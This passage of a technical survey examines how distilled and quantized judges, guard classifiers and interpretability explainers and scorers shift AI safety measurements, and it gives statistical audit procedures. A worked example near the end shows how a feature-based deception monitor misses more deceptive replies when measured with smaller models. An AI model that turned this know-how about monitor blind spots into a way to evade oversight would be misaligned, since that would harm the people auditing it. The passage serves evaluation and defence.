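| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large in the pairs that include Gemini and absent in the third pair. The score doesn't show which judge is closer to the truth, so three people labelled the answers to 100 questions. Relative to their labels, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least.

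The relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data matters a great deal. These scores are for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote it | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote it (judge: GPT-4 Turbo, writer: GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote it (judge: GPT-3.5 Turbo, writer: GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

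The second row is important for distillation because the judge's preferences survived two rounds of training almost intact. The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell to 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers the student had written, and it disappeared when the student only saw a few example answers in its prompt.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify the teacher was right 82% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

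Preference leakage is a form of differential error, because the judge's mistakes depend on which subject model wrote the text. In the example, GPT-4o and Gemini disagree about which student is better, so at least one of them is wrong. Randomizing the order of the answers does not remove this bias, just as it does not remove a preference for length.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect on questions that have a correct answer. A judge that would have made the same mistake as the subject model marks the wrong answer as correct, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. A student that has learned its teacher's mistakes might also be overrated in this way.

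The bias Li and colleagues found was smallest on mathematics and larger for subjective criteria, such as whether advice is responsible and considers the risks. That criterion is the closest to safety, but they did not test safety verdicts themselves. A small judge distilled from GPT-4o may also favour chat models trained on GPT-4o's answers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it would be expected if judges inherit preferences as easily as chat models do. Evaluators often can't rule it out, because few developers disclose which models' answers they trained on.

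### How distilled judges age

A distilled judge stays the same while the models it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three judges to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two written by the same model. The solutions came from older, weaker models, which solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and newer, stronger ones, which solved 42 to 50%.

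The judges learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o, but the problems' known answers determined which verdicts counted as correct. The judges therefore did not learn to treat GPT-4o's wrong verdicts as correct, so the effects of ageing can be distinguished from errors inherited from GPT-4o.

The table shows results for one of three training methods, DPO, in which the judge learns from pairs of good and bad verdicts. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the judge was right in both orders, so random guessing would give 25%.

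| Judge | No training: older / newer answers | Trained on older answers: older / newer | Retrained on newer answers: newer | Old judge with further training: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 / 27.8 | 39.4 / 33.9 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 / 29.1 | 56.4 / 54.9 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8 / 38.0 | 68.6 / 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.1 |

Across all nine combinations of model and training method, judges trained on older answers scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer ones. The same models without any judge training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so the age of the training answers does not fully explain the drop. Newer models' solutions seem to be harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler.

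The gain from retraining measures ageing better because it compares two judges on the same newer answers. Retraining from scratch helped in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older answers, the retrained judges were nearly as good as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better.

Training the old judge further on newer answers recovered about half of the raw accuracy gained by retraining from scratch for Llama, and almost none for the other two. These results don't support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that further training removes most of the need to start again. However, the further training made only one pass over the newer data, compared with three for retraining, so a longer run might do better.

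Judges' performance often dropped more on new questions than on newer answers. Judges did worse on questions absent from their training data in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10 points. A developer who splits labelled replies at random puts the same harmful request in both the training and the test data, and will overestimate how well the judge handles new requests. Jeon and colleagues avoided this by keeping all replies to a question in the same set.

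The loss on newer answers also depends on the subject. On multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, it was at most 1.8 points. The tests included no safety data, but if a judge trained on an older model's replies misses more of the harm in a newer model's replies, the newer model will look safer than it is.

### A guard model compressed several ways

Developers sometimes combine distillation with other compression. An early example is the safety classifier that Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, built at Meta to run on a phone. Starting from a general model with about a billion weights, they

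- removed 4 of its 16 layers and narrowed the rest;
- stored the weights in 4 bits, and trained the model with the rounding in place so that it could adapt;
- cut its output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a verdict needs;
- trained it to imitate the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3, which raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary training.

The result took up 440 megabytes, about a seventh of the size of the regular 1-billion-weight version. In English it was slightly better than that version, but the results in other languages varied:

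| Language | F1: regular → compressed | False alarms: regular → compressed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 → 0.904 | 9.0% → 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 → 0.873 | 1.2% → 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 → 0.847 | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 → 0.844 | 10.8% → 11.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 → 0.833 | 8.3% → 12.1% |

Fedorov and colleagues' figures show that the compressed model's false-alarm rate improved in none of the eight non-English languages, and its F1 was at least as high in only four. They say, however, that both measures are better in English and five of those eight languages. Switching to the compressed model could raise the measured harm rate of a well-behaved chat model by about 6 points in French and 7 in German, while hardly changing the English rate. Fedorov and colleagues don't give results after each step, so the cause could be the pruning, the rounding or the training.

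Scores for "safe" and "unsafe" can also hide a classifier's failure to use some harm categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* compared possible teacher models and found that the 1-billion-weight Llama Guard 3 largely failed to output the self-harm and sensitive-information labels.

Meta's next version, Llama Guard 4, is larger. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes it as a model with 12 billion weights that derives from the chat model Llama 4 Scout and also handles images. Newer alternatives include Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. *TRACE* (2026) tested both among 18 guard models and found that larger models within a family consistently detected harm better.

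*GLiGuard* (2026) trains a small classifier on safe and unsafe labels from an existing dataset, WildGuardTrain, and on GPT-4.1's labels for the type of harm and the jailbreak method. Any mistakes the classifier inherits from GPT-4.1 should therefore mostly affect the harm types and jailbreak methods it reports, while its reported harm rates depend on the quality of WildGuardTrain's labels.

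## Smaller and quantized models in automated interpretability

Explainers and scorers can go wrong in the same ways as judges, but their errors are harder to notice. Researchers often find interesting features in a sparse autoencoder by searching their descriptions for a word. If a small explainer describes a feature badly, the search doesn't return it, and nobody has a reason to look at it.

### From texts to a description

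Researchers start the pipeline by running a large sample of text through the subject model and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. One of their dictionaries (another name for a trained sparse autoencoder) had 131,000 features for each layer of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2. On average, 30% of a layer's features were active no more than 200 times in the sample, including 15% that were never active. No explainer could describe the features that were never active, because the sample had no examples of them.

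The explainer then gets snippets in which the feature is active, and its description depends on which snippets are selected. One feature responded to "buffer" and similar words. Given only the snippets with the strongest activity, the explainer described the feature as being about things that separate or protect. When the snippets came from the whole range of activity, the description also covered colloquial words such as "buff" and the name "Buffy", and its detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

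For another feature, the description produced from the wider selection was a vague one about words near prepositions and articles. It scored 0.54, barely above guessing, compared with 0.89 for the clear description about food and leftovers produced from the strongest snippets. These cases are hand-picked. Across more than 500 features, using only the strongest snippets lowered the median detection score by just 0.02.

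### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the explain-and-score method in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons (single units) in GPT-2. They tested the descriptions by simulation. In this test, the scorer gets the description and a text, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activity â and the true activity a:

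r = covariance(a, â) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of â)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true activity, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated to it.

In detection, described in the first section, the scorer judges only whether the feature is active anywhere in a snippet. In fuzzing, the software marks individual tokens in the snippet, and the scorer answers yes or no to whether they fit the description. If the description is "the tight end position in American football", the scorer should accept marks around "tight end" and reject marks around "about".

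A description can score well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised marked phrases such as "is needed", but 0.43 on detection because nearly every English text contains such a verb. A description of web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of each link were active.

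Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. Fuzzing scores matched the human ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The tests also differ greatly in cost. These are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 snippets each:

| Test | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
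| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At the late-2026 prices in the first section, detection would cost about $180 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and about $14,600 with Claude Fable 5.2, so the choice of scorer still makes a large difference for anyone testing every feature in every layer of a model.

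### Smaller explainers

Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and people. The table gives median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| People (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

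Description quality improved as the explainer grew from 8 to 70 billion weights, then levelled off. The levelling off may be due more to the tests than to the explainers. People scored no higher than Llama 70B on fuzzing and detection, but did clearly better on simulation, which requires a more precise description.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, looked for differences that a single score can hide. Their framework has four measures:

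- **Clarity.** A language model writes new texts from the description. Clarity is high if these texts activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates existing texts for whether they express the described concept. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on the texts that do.
- **Purity.** This uses the same ratings, but measures whether the texts with the strongest activity all express the concept. Purity is low if the feature also responds strongly to something the description leaves out.
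- **Faithfulness.** The experimenters turn the feature up or down and measure how much more often the concept then appears in the subject model's output.

Clarity and responsiveness both use the formula |2q − 1|, where q is the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a text without it. If the feature doesn't distinguish the two kinds of text, q is 0.5 and the score is 0.

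Puri and colleagues compared six explainers on the first three measures:

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 4-bit | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The largest drop is between 3 billion and 1 billion weights, partly because the smallest model often failed to answer in the required format. The differences above 3 billion are modest, but GPT-4o still scored 0.07 higher on clarity than the 4-bit, 70-billion-weight Llama. The study includes no 16-bit version of that Llama, so the gap could come from the model itself or from its 4-bit storage. Faithfulness was between 0.15 and 0.19 for every explainer except the smallest.

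In the same study, raising the number of active sentences given to the explainer as examples from 5 to 50 improved both clarity and purity by 0.04, as much as switching from Llama 8B to the 4-bit 70B model did. Someone who can only run a small explainer can therefore recover some of the loss by putting more examples in the prompt.

Another approach that takes little compute uses the subject model as its own explainer. Paulo and colleagues describe a method that inserts the feature's activity into the subject model in place of a word, then prompts the model to define that word. Because the explainer and the subject are the same model, the explainer's size can't be chosen separately.

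### An explainer trained on one metric

In 2024, Dami Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe neurons, using the descriptions that had scored highest on an automated simulation test. According to Puri and colleagues, the model outperformed GPT-4o-mini, so it seemed to be an explainer that was inexpensive to run, with no loss of quality.

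Puri and colleagues evaluated the Transluce descriptions for a random sample of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and found that many had high simulation scores but low purity. Keeping only the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores barely improved clarity and responsiveness, and it lowered purity.

One neuron was described as responding to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". The description had a simulation score of 0.77, and texts with such names did activate the neuron. But the description's purity was close to zero because the neuron also responded to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code. Puri and colleagues' own description, which mentioned only the word "is", had lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity.

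The likely cause is that the metric used to select the explainer's training data gave high scores to descriptions that predicted a neuron's activity, even if they covered only one of the things the neuron responds to. The explainer seems to have learned to write similarly incomplete descriptions, just as a judge distilled from a larger model learns its teacher's mistakes.

The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because Puri and colleagues used their framework to refine their own prompts. This gave their descriptions an advantage on its measures, just as Transluce's had an advantage on simulation. They also note that the two groups used different texts, which may explain part of the gap. The low purity of individual descriptions is more convincing, because anyone can check it by reading the texts that activate the neuron.

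For safety work, a description that covers only one of a feature's meanings can be worse than a vague one. If a feature responds both to unusual names and to attempts to hide information, an auditor who sees only the label "unusual names" may ignore the feature.

### Smaller scorers

A weaker scorer lowers the score even when the description is correct. Suppose that someone who applied a description perfectly would classify a share D of the snippets correctly, and that the scorer misapplies it on a random share ε of them. The scorer is right when it applies the description properly and the description is right, or when both fail and the two errors cancel out:

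score = D(1 − ε) + (1 − D)ε = ½ + (D − ½)(1 − 2ε)

If ε is 10%, a description with D = 0.95 scores 0.86, and one with D = 0.75 scores 0.70. Both scores fall towards 0.5, and the gap between the descriptions shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. A judge with equal error rates shrinks the gap between two subject models in the same way.

Paulo and colleagues also varied the scorer while keeping the descriptions the same:

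| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

By the formula, detection would drop from 0.74 to 0.70 if the 8-billion-weight model misapplied about 8% more of the descriptions than the 70-billion-weight one. However, the smaller model's fuzzing and detection scores, including the spread around the median, are identical to those in the explainer comparison. Both rows may come from a single run, in which case worse descriptions could explain part of the drop.

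Puri and colleagues measured scorers more directly by having several models rate how strongly texts expressed a described concept. The table shows the share of ratings that matched GPT-4o's.

| Scorer | Concept absent | Partly present | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 4-bit | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
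| GPT-4o-mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |

They conclude that models smaller than Llama-3.1-8B are probably inadequate for this task. Even Llama-3.1-8B may be a poor choice when the concept is rare. GPT-4o rated the concept as absent in 243,233 cases and clearly present in only 19,716. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on 18% of the "absent" cases, or about 44,000, which is more than twice the number of "clearly present" cases. The harm depends on how many of those 44,000 cases Llama-3.1-8B rated "clearly present", since the framework discards "partly present" ratings.

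GPT-4o-mini agreed with GPT-4o most often when the concept was absent, but it missed a fifth of the clear examples, compared with 7% for the 4-bit Llama. GPT-4o-mini was also the default scorer for the rest of the study, including the comparison of explainers, so those results depend on a small model's ratings. The reference ratings came from GPT-4o rather than people, which may favour GPT-4o-mini because both models come from the same company.

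The formula above assumes that a weak scorer misapplies all descriptions equally often, but it probably misapplies abstract ones more often. Almost any model can check whether a snippet contains the word "each", but deciding whether a speaker is trying to mislead someone requires following what the speaker knows and wants. If abstract descriptions do lead to more mistakes, a small scorer would give the lowest scores to the kind of features that matter most for safety, even when their descriptions are correct. None of these studies reports scores separately for abstract and concrete descriptions.

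### Explainers and scorers at 4 bits

Paulo and colleagues used a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer in most of their experiments. Their size comparisons probably used the 4-bit copy too, because the Llama 70B scores there match its scores elsewhere in the paper. Neither they nor Puri and colleagues compared the 4-bit copy with the 16-bit original, so the effect of quantization on these scores is unknown.

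Quantization probably has only a small effect on scorers. Detection and fuzzing scores are based on yes-or-no answers, so churn, the share of answers that flip, limits how far a score can move. The largest reward model that Shewale and colleagues tested flipped about 1.5% of its answers. If a 70-billion-weight scorer flipped 1.5%, the average detection score could move by at most 0.015, less than half the drop from replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B.

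The 4-bit Llama also did as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on fuzzing and detection. If 4-bit storage had made it much worse, the 16-bit original would have done much better than Claude. That seems unlikely but is possible, since Paulo and colleagues had not tuned their prompts for Claude.

The effect of quantization is harder to predict for explainers because they write text. In Kaya's experiments with chat models, even 8-bit storage changed the wording of most replies. A quantized explainer will probably word many descriptions differently but keep roughly the same meaning. This should have little effect on a detection score, but it matters to anyone who searches the descriptions by keyword.

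### What else moves a score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores depend on the details of the pipeline. They scored features from dictionaries for two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying five things separately:

- the source of the texts (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia or computer code);
- the random draw of ten snippets from the hundred with the strongest activity;
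- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the description, by paraphrasing it;
- the design of the dictionary.

They then estimated what share of the variation in scores came from each. The table gives the percentage for Pythia first, then for Apertus.

| Score | Text source | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Dictionary design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
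| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together affected every score more than dictionary design did, for both subject models. This is a problem because researchers often use these scores to argue that one dictionary is better than another.

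The explainer accounted for only 5 to 11% of the variation, but this is weak evidence about the effect of compression because the two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, are both small commercial models of similar ability. Gemini Flash was also the scorer throughout. Replacing one of the explainers with a 1-billion-weight model would have made the explainer's share much larger. The text source accounted for a large share partly because the sources included computer code, which is very different from ordinary prose.

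Even so, switching between the two explainers changed which features scored well. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.74 with Gemini Flash and 0.75 with GPT-4o-mini, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.57. This is the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and it would be 1 if each feature got the same score with both explainers. For detection, the averages were also nearly equal, and the correlation was higher, at 0.75. Comparing only averages can therefore miss many changes in individual features' scores, just as it can miss churn in a judge's verdicts.

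The large share attributed to the random draw in simulation is harder to trust. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. Each average covers about 240 features, so chance alone should have moved it by about 0.02. Something systematic must have differed between the draws, perhaps because the same random seed picked the same ranks from every feature's list. Detection doesn't have this problem, since its averages stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

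For one feature, the explainer wrote almost the same description in all five draws, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. So even if a compressed explainer writes nearly the same descriptions as the original, evaluators can't assume that the scores will match.

Changing the model used for measurement often shifts scores at least as much as changing the dictionary does. Paulo and colleagues found that a dictionary with 131,000 features had a median fuzzing score 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. Using the 8-billion-weight Llama as the scorer instead of the 70-billion-weight one lowered the fuzzing score by 0.06. If one group scored the larger dictionary with the small model and another scored the smaller dictionary with the large model, the smaller dictionary would probably wrongly appear better.

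### High scores without the description

A score is also hard to interpret if a simple rule that ignores the description could produce it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such rules in public test data, mainly 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features and their descriptions.

The number of marks in a snippet reveals whether the marks are correct. In snippets where the feature is active, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the snippet's peak activity. In the other snippets, it marks random tokens, and it bases how many on a count of all active tokens in the active snippets, including weakly active ones. Snippets with wrong marks therefore have more marks on average (3.6 compared with 1.9).

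Chen wrote a rule that labels a snippet "wrong" whenever it has the number of marks that the software gives to wrong snippets. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong snippets, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored these runs. The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks. A version that works from the snippets alone reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of 27 runs for a Gemma model, the difference between that version and the language models was unclear.

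The language models don't seem to have used the pattern of marks as a clue. Chen rebuilt the test so that right and wrong snippets had the same pattern, and counting marks then did no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so it must come from the words in the snippets, though not necessarily from the description.

The same experiment also showed a problem with reusing old scores. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.812 in the runs stored on Neuronpedia but 0.861 when Chen ran it locally on the original items. This difference of 0.05 is about as large as the one between an 8-billion-parameter scorer and a 70-billion-parameter one. Hosted and local copies of a model can differ in precision, software and prompt format, any of which could explain the change.

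Simulation tests have a similar weakness, since a rule that ignores the description can outscore a model that uses it. Neuronpedia cuts most of its stored text snippets for GPT-2 features so that the strongest activity falls on the middle token. A rule that predicts activity only on that token has an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activity. Jev, the classifier from the previous section, reached 0.48 on 49 of these features when given the description. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the five texts with the strongest activity come first in each file. Predicting activity only on those five gives a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's simulations.

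To test whether scorers use the description at all, Chen cut new snippets at random positions and gave the scorers either the right description or one from another feature. Jev's correlation was 0.33 with the right description and 0.01 with the wrong one. The correlations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama were 0.19 and 0.02. The smaller model did use the description, but its correlation was 59% of Jev's for the same descriptions.

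A small scorer trained on the stored snippets can do nearly as well without descriptions, so the score alone doesn't show that a scorer uses them. Chen trained an encoder with 23 million weights to predict activity in these snippets. It reached a correlation of 0.53 on new features when trained with descriptions and 0.44 when trained without them. The first encoder did rely on the descriptions, since it kept only 31% of its score when given the wrong ones. On the randomly cut snippets, its score fell to 0.19. A developer who trains a small scorer on data like this and tests it only on similar data could therefore overestimate how well it works on other text.

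None of this shows that published comparisons are wrong. Features that scored well with Jev on the stored snippets also tended to score well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When Chen rescored a pair of dictionaries with a published gap of 0.03, removing the clue in the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. But the test for reordered features was weak. When Chen planted a position clue in half of the features, the test did not flag a problem in any of 200 attempts.

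### An audit that searches for "deception"

A safety audit might use these descriptions to find features related to deception and monitor when they activate. The audit would miss any feature whose description doesn't contain a word related to deception. A larger explainer would only sometimes solve this.

Puri and colleagues removed line breaks from their texts before generating descriptions. A feature that responds to line breaks therefore had no suitable examples, and the explainer described it as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". A feature for deception in conversations could get an equally wrong label if the texts are mostly ordinary web pages.

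Other features are easier to recognise by what they make the model write than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the subject model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple theme, and its detection score was only 0.6. A feature that makes a model write misleading answers could be just as hard to recognise from the texts that activate it.

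The choice of explainer and scorer could change the result. Suppose that 50 features in a dictionary of 100,000 respond to some form of deception. A large explainer describes 40 of them with words such as "deception", "lying" or "misleading", and the search finds those 40. A small explainer describes only 25 in such terms and gives the rest vague labels such as "verbs about communication between people", so the search misses the other 25.

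The average score over all 100,000 features would hardly reveal the problem. Even if the small explainer wrote worthless descriptions for all 25 missed features, lowering their scores from 0.74 to 0.51, the average would fall by less than 0.0001.

The auditor may also discard descriptions that score below 0.70, to avoid relying on bad ones. If a small scorer applies abstract descriptions poorly, this cutoff could remove another 10 features, leaving 15.

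Suppose each deceptive reply activates 3 of the 50 features at random, and the monitor raises an alarm if it tracks at least one of those 3. The table shows how many of 1,000 deceptive replies the monitor would miss.

| Measuring models | Features watched | Deceptive replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Large explainer, no filter | 40 | 6 |
| Small explainer, no filter | 25 | 117 |
| Small explainer, filter with small scorer | 15 | 334 |

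If the developer used the large explainer last year and the small explainer and scorer this year, the number of alarms would fall from 994 to 666, and the subject model would seem a third less deceptive even though it had not changed.

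## How to detect a shift caused by compression

A developer can catch a false trend, like the drop in deception alarms above, by having the old and new measuring models score the same text. If the subject models' outputs stay fixed, any change in the result comes from the measurement. For a judge, the procedure is:

1. Save the subject models' replies together with the requests, the grading prompt and the cut-off, and leave all of them unchanged during the audit.
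2. Score every reply with the original judge and with the compressed one.
3. Run both judges again on the same replies to see how often each disagrees with itself.
4. For each subject model separately, count the verdicts that changed from "harmful" to "safe" and those that changed from "safe" to "harmful". Unreadable verdicts get their own category.
5. Compare the net changes with a tolerance chosen before the audit.

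This procedure doesn't require human labels. It also works for a scorer if the descriptions and snippets stay fixed. An evaluator who uses a hosted judge has to run it before the company retires the original model.

### The original judge's own instability

Some verdicts change even without compression. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that the software used to run a model can shift benchmark scores enough to change rankings, especially for models that reason at length. It recommends repeating evaluations and reporting the software. A compressed judge often runs on different software from the original. Unless the audit also runs the original on the compressed judge's software, it can't separate the effect of compression from that of the software.

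If repeat runs give identical text, as they did for Kaya's chat models, an 8-bit copy can show how much a nearly harmless change affects the results.

When verdicts do vary between runs, the repeats show how much of the churn is noise. Suppose the original flags a certain reply with probability p and the copy flags it with probability q. The two disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the copy with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those two self-disagreement rates from the first rate leaves

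excess churn = (p − q)²

Excess churn, the churn left after subtracting noise, is zero if the copy treats the reply exactly as the original does. Unlike total churn, it doesn't limit how far the harm rate can move. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4 for a group of borderline replies, the judges disagree with each other on 52% of them and each disagrees with itself on 48%. Excess churn is then 4%, but the harm rate in that group has fallen by 20 points.

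### Comparing shifts between subject models

The next table shows an invented audit with 1,000 replies from each of two subject models.

| Subject model | Harmful, original judge | Harmful to safe | Safe to harmful | Harmful, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 25 | 15 | 130 |
| B | 125 | 14 | 26 | 137 |

A's rate fell by 1.0 point and B's rose by 1.2, so the gap between them changed by 2.2 points and their ranking reversed. Pooling the models hides this shift, because 39 verdicts changed in one direction and 41 in the other, which nearly cancel out. Testing each model separately also fails to detect it, because McNemar's statistic is 2.5 for A and 3.6 for B, both below the usual cut-off of 3.84.

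The right test is on the difference between the two shifts. The standard error of one model's shift is

√((churn − shift²) / n)

which is 0.63 points here for each model. Combining the two gives 0.89 points for the change in the gap, and a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 4.0 points. The copy has therefore changed the comparison between A and B, although neither model's own shift is statistically clear.

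Measured harm rates can shift by different amounts even without differential error, because a copy that misses the same extra share of harm from every subject model lowers the rate most for the model with the most harm. To check for differential error, an evaluator can divide each model's flips in each direction by the number of verdicts that could have flipped that way. In the example, the copy dropped 18% of the original's flags on A and 11% on B, and it added flags to 1.7% of A's "safe" replies and 3.0% of B's. If these rates had been the same for both models, the gap would have moved by only about a quarter of a point.

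*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used similar reasoning to test whether judges favour models from their own company. It first subtracted each judge's general leniency, measured on the other companies' models. GPT-5.5 still rated its own answers about 11 points higher than expected. However, the 95% interval in a related regression included zero, and the study had only 200 answers.

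### Equivalence testing

When McNemar's test finds no significant change, the copy may be as good as the original, or the sample may be too small to show a difference. An equivalence test separates these cases. The evaluator sets a tolerance, for example 2 points, and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 2 points or more and one to rule out a rise of that size. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the shift that lies entirely within ±2 points.

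Churn is 4% in every row of the next table and the net shift is nearly the same, but the conclusion depends on the sample.

| Replies | Harmful to safe | Safe to harmful | McNemar's statistic | 90% interval for the shift, points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 5 | 0.3 | −2.6 to +1.2 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 1.6 | −1.8 to +0.2 | Within tolerance |
| 20,000 | 480 | 320 | 32 | −1.0 to −0.6 | A real shift, but within tolerance |

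An evaluator who used only McNemar's test would accept the copy with 300 replies and reject it with 20,000, even though more data should make it easier to confirm that a copy is acceptable.

The sample needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the copy's true shift is zero, is approximately

n = 8.57 × churn / tolerance²

where 8.57 is (1.645 + 1.282)², from the bell-curve values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. For a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives:

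| Churn | Example from earlier sections | Replies to check one model's rate | Replies per model to check a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3-billion-weight reward model, NF4 | 430 | 860 |
| 4% | 1-billion-weight reward model, NF4 | 860 | 1,710 |
| 6% | 7-billion-weight judge, round-to-nearest | 1,290 | 2,570 |
| 12% | Switching between similar safety judges | 2,570 | 5,140 |
| 37% | Switching between dissimilar safety judges | 7,920 | 15,850 |

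The required sample grows in proportion to churn, so approving a different judge takes far more replies than approving a quantized copy. Halving the tolerance to 1 point quadruples every sample size. Even a small true shift increases the sample needed to pass the test. At 4% churn, a copy with a true shift of 1 point needs about 2,500 replies instead of the 860 needed with no shift.

The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few flips, but a simpler check works for very stable copies. If 150 randomly chosen replies produce no flips, churn is below 2% with 95% confidence, so the rate can't have moved by more than 2 points.

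An evaluator needs a rough estimate of the churn to choose a sample size. A pilot with a few hundred replies is enough to provide one, and is more reliable than the noise formula. The evaluator should base the tolerance on the decision the results will inform. For example, if the closest pair of subject models is 5 points apart, a 2-point change in that gap doesn't alter the ranking. The evaluator should set the tolerance before seeing the results, because otherwise they could widen it until the copy passed.

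*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang et al., 2026) used an equivalence test on quantized AI agents that handle customer requests. The study compared 4-bit agents with their 16-bit originals in ten combinations of model and task type, with 456 runs of each. No change in success rate was significant after correcting for multiple tests. With a tolerance of 7.5 points, seven of the ten combinations passed the equivalence test. For the other three, the intervals were wider than the tolerance, so the study reports "no detectable change" rather than equivalence.

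Their tolerance would be too wide for most judges, since it would accept a copy that erased a 7-point lead. But they handled repeated runs carefully. They ran each task four times and, because the four results for a task are not independent, calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. An evaluator with several replies to each harmful request should likewise resample whole requests.

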